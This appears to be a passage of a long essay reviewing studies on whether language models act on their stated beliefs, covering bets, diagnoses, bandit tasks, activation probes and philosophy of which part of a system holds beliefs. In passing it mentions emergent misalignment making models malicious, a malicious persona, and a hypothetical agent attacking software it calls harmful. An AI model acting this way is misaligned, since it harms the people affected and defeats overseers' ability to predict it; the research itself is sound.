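| It objects to betting. | It refuses at any odds but acts on the same credence elsewhere. |
| It has misunderstood the odds. | It accepts once somebody has worked out the value for it. |
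| It acts against its own judgment. | It says that accepting would be better and still refuses. |

A single refusal cannot distinguish these explanations. One has to see many decisions that depend on the same credence.

### Sixteen answers from one credence

Smolin and Wilder designed their experiment for this purpose. Besides the kidney patients, it covered games of Werewolf and social science experiments. In Werewolf, players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. For the social science experiments, the model had to predict which of two conditions would produce the higher average result. Of the 16 questions about each case, three asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision.

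One of those decisions was plain, such as whether to screen a patient. The other 12 framed the choice as a threshold, a pair of penalties or a bet, the three equivalent forms that had caused errors in weaker models. In one set, the threshold was 33.3 percent, missing a case was twice as bad as a needless screening, and the bet gained 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if not, so the break-even credence was 1/3 in all three forms. In other sets, it was 20, 10 and 5 percent.

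Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden credence z lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They had to restrict how z could affect the answers, because a single number can encode any behaviour at all if the decoding rule is complicated enough. In one version of their model, the odds that the model acts are:

odds of acting = k × (odds of z / odds of the instructed threshold)^β

Here k allows for a general readiness or reluctance to act, and β, which should be positive, measures how sharply the model responds to its credence. Suppose k = 1 in the earlier bet. A credence of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which is 3 times the odds of 0.5 at the threshold of 1/3. With β = 1, the model accepts with odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent of the time. With β = 3, it accepts with odds of 27 to 1, or 96 percent of the time. Stronger models behaved more like the second case, switching from one action to the other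 near a particular credence.

The researchers fitted the general rules on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

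In these tests, each question could have its own fitted threshold, so a model could be predictable without being rational. A model that took the bet only when its credence was above 66 percent would be perfectly predictable, but it would wrongly refuse every bet when its credence was between 33 and 66 percent. A harder test used the formula above with the same k and β for every kind of question, and predicted decisions in a framing or subject left out of the fitting. The strongest models remained very predictable, while the weaker ones became much less so. The weaker models' trouble with bets fits this, because they seem to have had a usable credence but applied the wrong threshold to it. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since risk aversion could explain it.

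The 16 answers may agree only because they are about the same patient. Any competent system will give a very sick patient a high probability and recommend screening, even if it works out each answer separately. A branching experiment by Smolin and Wilder partly answers this objection. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case came from which reasoning the model had in its context. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities given after the same reasoning than from ones given after different reasoning about the same case. The patient was the same throughout, so something in the instance was affecting both the stated probability and the decision.

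### What a stated probability leaves out

If a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, it should reflect all the relevant information the model had when it decided. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that requires no assumptions about how much the model values each outcome.

Suppose a model gives 40 patients the same 30 percent probability of heart disease, then diagnoses 20 of them with it and clears the other 20. If that probability reflected all the model's information about the patients, the two groups should have the disease equally often. If the diagnosed patients have it more often, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. The model's choices should also shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill when the stated probability rises.

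Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that the data can establish without knowing the model's goals. If both hold, some roughly rational agent that really believed the stated probabilities would have produced the same data. The proof allows for agents that choose partly at random. A model that misreports its beliefs cleverly enough could still meet both conditions.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of diagnosis: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so neither answer could influence the other.

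Every model failed the first condition on every task, though mostly by small amounts. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by about 5 or 6 percent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and both settings of GPT-5, and by about 15 percent for Llama. Correcting the probabilities for general over- or underconfidence did not remove the failures. Some may not be serious, because even a model that only rounded 27 and 33 percent to 30 would fail. The second condition held clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and only one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it.

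### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models, in three settings.

The first was a prediction market. As a warm-up, the models had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put heads at 25 percent. A ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 25 cents in this market and is worth 50 cents on average. Someone who wants to maximise expected money should bet the full $100 on heads, and someone who values money logarithmically should bet a third of it. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got this exactly right.

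The models then gave probabilities for real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and, in a separate prompt, bet on them. No model chose the side favoured by its own probability in more than 79 percent of its bets, and the GPT models usually chose the other side. Each model mostly chose the same side whether it was supposed to value money directly or logarithmically, so the bets were not random.

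A common beginner's mistake might explain part of this. If you think an event is 60 percent likely and the market price implies 80 percent, you should bet against it, because a ticket that costs 80 cents is worth only 60 to you. A model that backs whichever outcome it thinks is more likely would bet on the event. The coin toss could not have exposed this mistake, since neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The market price is also evidence, and a sensible forecaster would move towards it, but that is a reason to bet less, not to switch sides.

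In the second setting, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues used a score from −1 to 1 to measure whether models searched more often when their confidence was lower, without assuming that any particular level of doubt called for a search. Scores were mostly positive but far from 1, and some were about zero. In the third setting, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were only moderately more willing to give up answers they had been unsure of.

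Better calibrated models, whose confidence more closely matched how often they were right, were hardly more consistent. But asking the small models to state their confidence at the end of their first answer made them noticeably more consistent on one of the two measures. A model may act more easily on a belief it has written down.

Pal and colleagues accept that their three methods of measuring confidence may be flawed, since the results did not agree well. They think it equally possible that the models have no fixed confidence to measure.

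Another test is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and no answer scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly keep answering when penalties are high, even though their stated confidence is informative. A simple rule that withheld answers when the stated confidence was too low would have scored much better. Tsvilodub and colleagues had found something similar in a task involving flights, in which a formula used a model's beliefs better than the model did.

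In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), by contrast, the models had to decide whether to take on tasks where failure was penalized. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but they still decided badly because those estimates were too optimistic. Making such a model act more faithfully on its beliefs would not help, because the fault is in the beliefs.

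### Playing somebody else

A model that plays a character has a goal of its own, to do what that character would do. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used this goal in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* to test whether a model's beliefs about people guide how it plays them. They tested Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

In the trust game, a player starts with $10 and may send some of it to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers asked each model how traits such as age or openness affect what people send, then had it play 50 characters and compared its answers with what the characters sent. The predicted and observed orders agreed only moderately. When the models forecast what one character would do over several rounds, their forecasts mostly got less accurate further ahead.

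Putting a model's own stated beliefs into its instructions raised the typical rank correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma.

These results are weaker evidence about acting on beliefs than the bets are. A character has many traits at once, and a model could have sound beliefs about each trait but none about how they combine. People also often mispredict how they would behave in a game, and we don't conclude from this that they lack beliefs.

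### Working out the right move and making another

In the experiments with bets and diagnoses, the stated belief and the action came from separate prompts. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) got both from a single response in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. Their task had a row of coloured buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own hidden average. The player had 50 presses to get the highest total reward. Pressing the best button so far earns a steady reward, but a button the player has hardly tried might be better.

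A well-known rule for this problem scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The less often the player has pressed a button, the larger its bonus. The player presses untried buttons first. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest score.

The model identified the right button in 87 percent of its written calculations. In those cases, it still pressed the button with the highest score only 21 percent of the time, and about 60 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This looks much like weakness of will, since the model wrote down the better choice immediately before making a worse one.

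A less dramatic reading is that the model worked out what the rule recommended without believing that it should follow the rule. It might have done the calculation as an exercise and then chosen on other grounds. But its instructions were to act on the scores, so on this reading it failed to follow its instructions.

Gemma failed mostly because it tried too few of the buttons. When the researchers had every button pressed once at the start, it performed almost as well as the rule. They also trained smaller versions of Gemma with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. The trained models explored more and acted more often on what they had worked out.

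The stakes would be higher with an agent that could attack real software. Suppose it says, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful, and then attacks anyway. Its answer doesn't necessarily mean it judged that it should not attack, because it could think the attack harmful but required by its task. It might also have been acting in a different role when it answered the separate question. Either way, anyone who relied on that answer to predict the agent's behavior would be wrong.

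### Splitting regret in a grid world

A bad decision can come from a false belief, an odd goal or a failure to act on either. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these three causes separately inside gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model. The model had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At each step it received the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and moved one square.

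The researchers trained probes to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its activations. Together these gave a probability for every possible state. They also fitted a value for each state, chosen so that the model's moves would tend to lead to states with higher values. They then calculated how much expected value each move lost compared with always knowing the state and choosing the best move. This loss is the expected regret, and it has two parts:

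belief–action gap = (expected value of the best move, given the belief) − (expected value of the move made)

value of information = (expected value of choosing after learning the state) − (expected value of the best move, given the belief)

In the refused bet, for example, accepting with a credence of 0.6 has an expected value of 0.8, and refusing has a value of 0. Somebody who could learn the outcome first would accept only when it was favourable, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Refusing therefore has an expected regret of 1.2, of which 0.8 is the belief–action gap and 0.4 is due to not knowing the outcome.

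Okcu and colleagues compared moves that they forced from the model at once with moves it made after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

| Average per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning appeared to bring the model's moves closer to its beliefs while making those beliefs less certain, but it is more likely that the location probe had trouble reading the location after reasoning than that the model had become unsure of where it was. On states it had not seen in training, the probe identified the exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. Guessing would be right about 2.6 percent of the time, so the probe did find something, and before reasoning it was nearly always within one square. But the grid was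 in the prompt the whole time, and the model was usually right when the researchers asked it about walls next to it.

A less certain belief also shrinks the gap by itself. Somebody who is certain which of two doors hides a prize acts against that belief by opening the other one, but if they think the doors are equally likely, neither choice goes against their belief. Part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 could therefore come from the weaker probe.

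The value model is also weak. With only four moves to choose from, it predicted 29.2 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after reasoning. If the fitted values do not describe what the machine was trying to do, a move they rate poorly is not evidence that the machine failed to act on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. The direction of the change is plausible, and it held across several settings of the value model, but I distrust its size.

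Individual moments are easier to interpret. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases are striking but few, and the researchers chose them because they were failures.

### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. They defined the point of commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move never changed. The median point of commitment came 49 percent of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move changed six times on average before it. When the model stated a final choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens.

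Out of 682 changes in the model's preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of its six reports about the grid was correct. The reports covered simple facts, such as whether there was a wall to the left or whether the model had the key. They did not cover which route was shortest, which is probably the belief that changed. So this result does not show that the model's choices changed without a change in belief.

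To find out what controlled the choice, the researchers first put the reasoning from one decision after the prompt from another. The model assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that fit that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the prompt's position. It followed the reasoning even though the grid in the prompt showed a different situation.

They also added a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the preferred move to that choice when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 percent of the time when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 percent of cases.

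Changing the activations was much less effective. Okcu and colleagues could tell how settled the choice was from the activations at the last dozen tokens of reasoning, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random push did. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision worked 20.8 percent of the time at best. The information may be spread over more of the text than the researchers altered, as it seemed to be in the flight experiment.

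### Whether the studies disagree

All these studies compare beliefs with choices, but they use different things to stand for the belief and make different assumptions about the goal.

| Study | What stood for the belief | What stood for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | One credence inferred from many answers | Payoffs in the prompt, or a fitted threshold |
| Yamin and colleagues | A stated probability | Any values that depend only on the decision and the patient's condition |
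| Pal and colleagues | A stated probability, or one measured from the model's outputs | Payoffs or instructions in the prompt |
| Mannekote and colleagues | A stated view of how people behave | Playing the character faithfully |
| Schmied and colleagues | A written calculation | Pressing the button with the highest score |
| Okcu and colleagues | Probes of the activations | Values fitted to the model's own moves |

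The sharpest apparent conflict is between Smolin and Wilder's results and those of Pal and colleagues, because both studies used bets. Much of this conflict is probably due to the age of the models. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model was GPT-5.6 Terra, and their weaker models had many of the faults that Pal and colleagues describe. Smolin and Wilder also asked for reasoning before every answer, and their bets stated plain gains and losses instead of a market price that the model had to compare with its own view.

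Their measures differ as well. If a model always demanded twice the confidence it should before acting, Smolin and Wilder would find its decisions highly predictable from a single credence, while Pal and colleagues would find that many of its bets did not match its stated beliefs. Both findings would be right, because the model would have beliefs that help an observer predict what it will do, which is McCarthy's standard of usefulness, but would act on them badly by the standard of expected utility.

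Yamin and colleagues' results fall between the two. They suggest that a strong model's stated probability is close to the belief that guides its decisions but doesn't fully capture it. The newest models seem to pass the action test fairly well for single decisions with clear payoffs. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work.

The results on written beliefs are harder to reconcile. Gemma 2 27B ignored its own calculations in the button task and gained nothing from being shown its beliefs in the trust game. Yet gpt-oss-20b followed its written reasoning even when that reasoning came from a different situation. Training may explain the difference. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss-20b to reason before it answers. This rewards a model for basing its answer on what it has written, and similar training made the smaller Gemma models act more on what they had worked out.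 Two models tested on different tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, but if it is right, how well a machine acts on its beliefs depends partly on whether its training rewarded it for doing so.

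## Which part of the machine has the beliefs

The heating controller failed the action test after an engineer added a cut-out that kept the heater off at the peak price. It failed because it believed that the heater should run but did not run it. That result assumes that the cut-out is part of the controller. If we treat the cut-out as a separate device on the wire to the heater, the controller passes, because it sent the right signal and the cut-out blocked it.

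All four tests require an observer to decide what belongs to a subsystem before asking what it believes, because the predicate B(s, w) applies to the subsystem's states.

| Test | Situation | With a narrow boundary | With a wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Two controllers share a warm room, and the cold sensor of one is stuck at "cold". | Each controller is consistent, and one is mistaken. | The pair believes that the room is cold and that it is not. |
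| Reasoning | The bits c and o determine h. | The bit h alone does not reason, because signals from outside set it. | The three bits together reason from beliefs about the room and the window. |
| Observation | The cold sensor is stuck. | Without its sensor, the controller is connected to the sensor and correctly registers its signal. | With its sensor, the controller is connected to the room and gets the temperature wrong. |
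| Action | The cut-out keeps the heater off. | Without the cut-out, the controller sends the signal it believes it should. | With the cut-out, the controller does not do what it believes it should. |

The wiring is the same in both columns. The step from c and o to h is an inference within the larger subsystem, but for h alone it is a message from outside.

### Cutting the lines in different places

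McCarthy and Hayes faced the same difficulty with the word *can*. They tested what a subsystem can do by cutting its output lines and feeding in signals by hand, so what a person can do depends on where one makes the cut.

| Where one cuts | What the person can do | What the person cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| At the joints, so that any movement is available | Jump over a building, or run at top speed for an hour | Fit through a hole that is too small |
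| At the nerves that run from the spinal cord to the muscles | Ride a unicycle without having learned to | Jump over a building |
| Between an imagined "organ of will" and the rest of the brain | Dial the digits of the President's secret number if somebody reads them out | Dial the President's secret number without being told it |

The organ of will makes decisions and sends them to the main part of the brain, which contains the person's knowledge of particular facts and tries to carry the decisions out. An observer who applied the action test to the organ of will alone would therefore find few beliefs for it to act on. Most of the beliefs would be in the rest of the brain, which makes no decisions.

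McCarthy and Hayes did not pick one of these cuts as correct. They thought people use several senses of *can*, sometimes two in the same sentence.

### The Martians and the counting argument

Some divisions still seem better than others. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people interacting, while the other treats all the heads as one subsystem and all the bodies as another. To persuade the second Martian, the first can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads. When the meeting ends, the heads will stop interacting with each other but not with their bodies.

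McCarthy and Hayes tried to turn this into a mathematical argument. Take an automaton with k states and no inputs, and a grid with m rows and n columns, where m and n are both at least k. Write each state of the automaton in a different square. The rows then serve as the states of one subsystem and the columns as the states of another, so every way of filling in the grid describes the automaton as two interacting parts. The number of ways is:

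(mn choose k) × k!

For four states and a 4-by-4 grid, one can choose the four squares in 1,820 ways and arrange the states in them in 24 ways, which makes 43,680. (The formula in the paper lacks the second k, evidently a misprint, since it would give a number with over 5,000 digits.)

Most of these descriptions are useless, because each part has to signal nearly its whole state to the other. A good division needs only a few different signals between the parts. McCarthy and Hayes proposed comparing the number of automata with k states to the number of pairs of subsystems that exchange few signals. They left the calculation unfinished, calling it "not worth working out in detail", but said it shows that few automata have a good division, so it would be very unusual for one to have two. They concluded that the customary division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a unique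 and objective status.

Good divisions do become rare as automata grow, as the extreme case in which the parts exchange no signals shows. Suppose 16 states fill a 4-by-4 grid. Each state can lead to any of the 16, so there are 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, automata. For a given way of filling the grid, each part has four states and 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, which makes 65,536 pairs of rules. Ignoring the order of the rows and columns and which part is which, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ ways to fill the grid. At most 1.2 × 10¹⁵ automata therefore divide into two independent parts, or fewer than one in 15,000. With only four states in a 2-by-2 grid, at most 48 of the 256 automata do.

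But this does not make them unique. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla sit in three sealed rooms. We can separate any one of them from the other two, and no signals will pass between the two parts. An automaton with one good division may well have others, because it may consist of many loosely connected pieces. The argument gives a good reason not to group all the heads together, but we can't use it to decide whether to ascribe a belief to a person, a couple or a committee.

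### Whether a part of something can believe

Some philosophers think that only whole creatures have beliefs. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused brain scientists of a mereological fallacy, a mistake about parts and wholes. They argue that words like "believes" and "decides" get their meaning from what people say and do, and that a brain does not say or do those things. In Hacker's comparison, a clock keeps time but its fusée, the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring, does not. The objection does not apply to every psychological word, because a part of the body, such as a leg, can hurt.

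*Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) agrees that neither brains nor their parts think, but questions whether the mistake in saying they do is to attribute to a part what belongs to the whole. A brain is part of a human body, but it is not clear that it is also part of a person.

Daniel Dennett replied that parts can have beliefs of a simpler sort. He ascribes increasingly simple psychological attributes to smaller and smaller parts of the brain (Balderas Rosas, 2014, *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*). He agrees that crediting these parts with beliefs in the full sense would be a fallacy. But a small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is, and part of a brain might similarly sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. William Lycan developed a related view in *Consciousness* (1987), which compares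 a person to a corporation whose departments have their own departments, down to units that do something purely mechanical.

In his earlier work, Dennett separated the personal and sub-personal levels more sharply. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, credits him with introducing the term "sub-personal" for explanations that concern a person's parts. She defends his original distinction, which she thinks has been lost in much of the later work.

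The clock shows that the objection has to be judged case by case. The whole movement keeps time, even outside its case, but the fusée alone doesn't. McCarthy and Hayes already treated a person as a subsystem of the room, so being part of something larger cannot by itself make it a mistake to ascribe beliefs to something. It would be a mistake to ascribe them to a part that lacks the abilities that made the ascription useful. The bit h on its own is like the fusée, while the three bits together are more like the movement. The same issue arises in Searle's story of a person who follows rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language, since one reply is that the whole room understands it.

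### States that carry information but are not beliefs

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) examines what a part can hold that the whole does not believe. A subdoxastic state helps to cause a belief and can carry information, but is not a belief. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz, who made two copies of a random pattern of dots, shifted a patch sideways in one, and showed one copy to each eye. People saw the patch in front of or behind the rest but could not say why. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but they had no belief about it.

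Stich finds two differences between such states and beliefs. People can usually report what they believe, and their beliefs can combine with almost any others to yield new ones. He illustrates the second difference with an example from grammar. Suppose a speaker's brain stores some rule of grammar r, and the speaker comes to believe that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believed r would conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but the ordinary speaker would not, because the stored rule affects judgments about sentences and very little else.

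Such a state can pass the reasoning test as McCarthy and Hayes wrote it. If an observer counts r as one of the speaker's beliefs, the belief that a certain sentence is grammatical follows from r and other stored rules, and the speaker's judgment would change if r did. But r fails the stricter requirement suggested by Evans's two speakers, that a belief should lead to different conclusions when combined with different beliefs. If the observer instead considers only the speaker's language system, r may combine freely with everything else in that system, so the system could believe r even though the speaker does not.

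Gilbert Harman drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts. He held that perception involves inference starting with the stimulation of the retina, and that people infer only from beliefs, so the stimulations must be beliefs too. Stich agreed that perception probably involves inference but denied that only beliefs can take part in it. The dispute is partly about words, but if Harman's usage prevailed, psychologists would need a new word for the states that people can report and use in all their thinking. A repairer would need one too, because somebody who hears that a program believes r will expect r to affect everything it does.

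Declan Smithies (2019) rejects Stich's explanation of the difference. In a post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he argues that a state is a belief only if it disposes the person to make a conscious judgment. On his view, somebody who is disposed to judge that r but never draws the conclusion about Chomsky believes r and is being irrational. Somebody who draws the conclusion but is not disposed to judge that r does not believe r. Smithies also points out that nobody is irrational merely because a subdoxastic state conflicts with a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. An observer who counted the visual system's states as the person's beliefs would wrongly conclude that the person's beliefs contradict each other.

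Language models also have states that look subdoxastic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the method taught in school, carrying the one. A model can also report a fact without being able to reason with it. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained could state certain facts on their own but never combine them with others, so by Stich's standard those facts were hardly beliefs.

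### Weights, instances and personas

With a language model, it is unclear even where the whole machine begins and ends. A company may run the same weights in many conversations at once, and a single conversation can move between computers, switch to another model, or take on a different character.

The weights do badly on the 1969 tests. They belong to the function A₁, which turns one state into the next, rather than to the state a₁. They do not change after training, so they cannot acquire new beliefs by reasoning or observation. The weights may still store the information that Paris is the capital of France, but something can store a belief without having it, just as a person's brain cells store memories without remembering anything themselves.

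In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers also rejects the weights as the thing that users talk to. He says a system has a quasi-belief whenever its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his reasons for rejecting the weights: a model in this sense is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its outputs in different conversations vary too much to fit one set of beliefs.

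The hardware is no better a candidate for the thing that has the beliefs. In a single conversation, a computer in New York may produce the first reply, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, and each may be handling many other conversations at the same time. Treating each computer as a believer would be rather like grouping the heads together.

That leaves the instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation. But services sometimes switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread, and they add two candidates based on a persona, a stable character with its own values and traits. An instance-persona is the part of an instance during which one persona is active. A model-persona is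 the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, in whatever conversation it appears. The number of believers depends on which candidate has the beliefs.

| Candidate | Two conversations with the same model and persona | One conversation in which the model changes | One conversation in which the persona changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One believer | Two | One |
| Instance | Two | Two | One |
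| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Instance-persona | Two | Two | Two |
| Model-persona | One | Two | Two |

The first Martian's argument supports the view that the instance has the beliefs. As a network processes text, it stores lists of numbers for each token and uses them at every later step through a mechanism called attention. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, has read 100 tokens, its next step draws on 64,000 of these lists, each made up of 128 numbers. About 8 million numbers therefore pass between the steps of one conversation, while nothing passes between separate conversations.

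When another model takes over partway through a text, it cannot use the first model's stored numbers, so it has to read the text again and compute its own. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate what can get lost with an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". Before Claude began its line, its activations represented "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might aim for "habit" instead. The two models share only the text, so the second seems more like an author finishing someone else's poem than one continuing their own.

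In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) challenges the idea of threads with a more extreme case, in which two models take turns writing one token each. He expects the result would still be coherent, though he has not tried it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the level of single tokens. Another reading is that coherent text is poor evidence of a single believer, since two people who know each other well can also take turns writing a sensible sentence.

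The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts through even an ordinary conversation, because only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect each step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers provide a much richer connection. But a computer can recreate those numbers almost exactly from the transcript and the weights, and companies routinely do this when a conversation moves to another computer. So one could object that the numbers add nothing to the connections Birch already counted.

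Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged and shifted only the numbers stored for the model's own earlier words, by about 15 percent towards its usual assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Without the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with it, the model called itself a language model every time. The stored numbers therefore influence what the model says about itself even when the text stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, and it tested one model on one conversation.

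### When the character changes

The same conversation raises the question of whether the ghost and the assistant are two believers. Congdon notes that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once when someone steers it to play a villain, so he doubts that they are psychological states. They might just be predictions about what such a character would say.

There is some evidence that a change of persona can alter what a model represents as true, and not only what it says. Researchers have trained models on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code and found that the models became malicious on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their internal representations of what is true, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly.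 An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the earth is round. If a model's representation of the earth's shape changed along with its persona, and its other conclusions changed to match, there would be a better case that the change had produced a new believer.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, but which statements it classifies as true depends on the persona. A researcher who used this direction to probe the model's beliefs would be reading the current persona's beliefs.

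Beckmann and Butlin compare a change of persona with the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod passed through his head in 1848. His friends said he was no longer Gage, but he kept his memories, and most people would say he was the same man before and after the accident. A new persona likewise has access to everything the instance stored under the old one, so by the first Martian's standard the two personas form a single subsystem. Another difficulty for the instance-persona is that the persona seems to be active only while the model writes. When Qwen read the user's messages, its activations along the same direction hardly depended on which persona had been answering. If the persona exists only while the model is writing, something else must observe the user's messages.

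Treating the model-persona as the believer raises a different problem, because it could hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. Suppose one user credibly tells the assistant persona about an event that happened after its training, and another user, in a separate conversation, credibly tells it something incompatible. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But a person can notice the change, while the two conversations exchange no signals and nothing in the system could detect the conflict. Anyone predicting the answers in both conversations would need a separate list of beliefs for each anyway.

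For most uses of the tests, the instance seems the best choice. It changes as it reads and writes, it can act through tools, and, as Filbry and colleagues found, a model's probabilities are much more consistent with one another within one chat than across several. But even an instance does not have a fixed set of beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found that different reasoning about the same case led to different credences. The other boundaries are still useful. Somebody who wants to know what training taught a model should compare many instances, and somebody worried about a malicious persona should follow it from one conversation to another. *The Artificial Self* (2026) similarly argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary.

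### An agent that rejects its own conclusion

An instance can also contain processes that disagree. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't point to any error. The part of the agent that judges its own work accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. It now holds a belief that it also believes is unjustified, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

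Agolli argues that giving such an agent a veto, so that it drops any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, can make the agent worse. Suppose the process that keeps or drops conclusions uses an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose also that the self-assessment has no access to this signal but can use the result of a separate, fallible check. In Agolli's invented example, 1,000 conclusions have received a warning, and 900 of them came from defective reasoning.

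| Internal signal | Separate check | Agent's conclusion | Self-assessment | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | Keeps | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Not favourable | Keeps | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | Drops | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Not favourable | Drops | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one, it scores 50 without the veto and 37 with it. The agent would do even better if it kept the disputed conclusions and checked them before reporting them, provided that checking takes little enough effort.

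Agolli does not claim that any current system works like this. Some studies have found that probes detect a model's errors better than the model does when asked. Others have found that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it will give up an answer under pressure. None has measured a signal of sound reasoning, rather than of a correct answer, that guides what the model keeps but is unavailable to its self-assessment.

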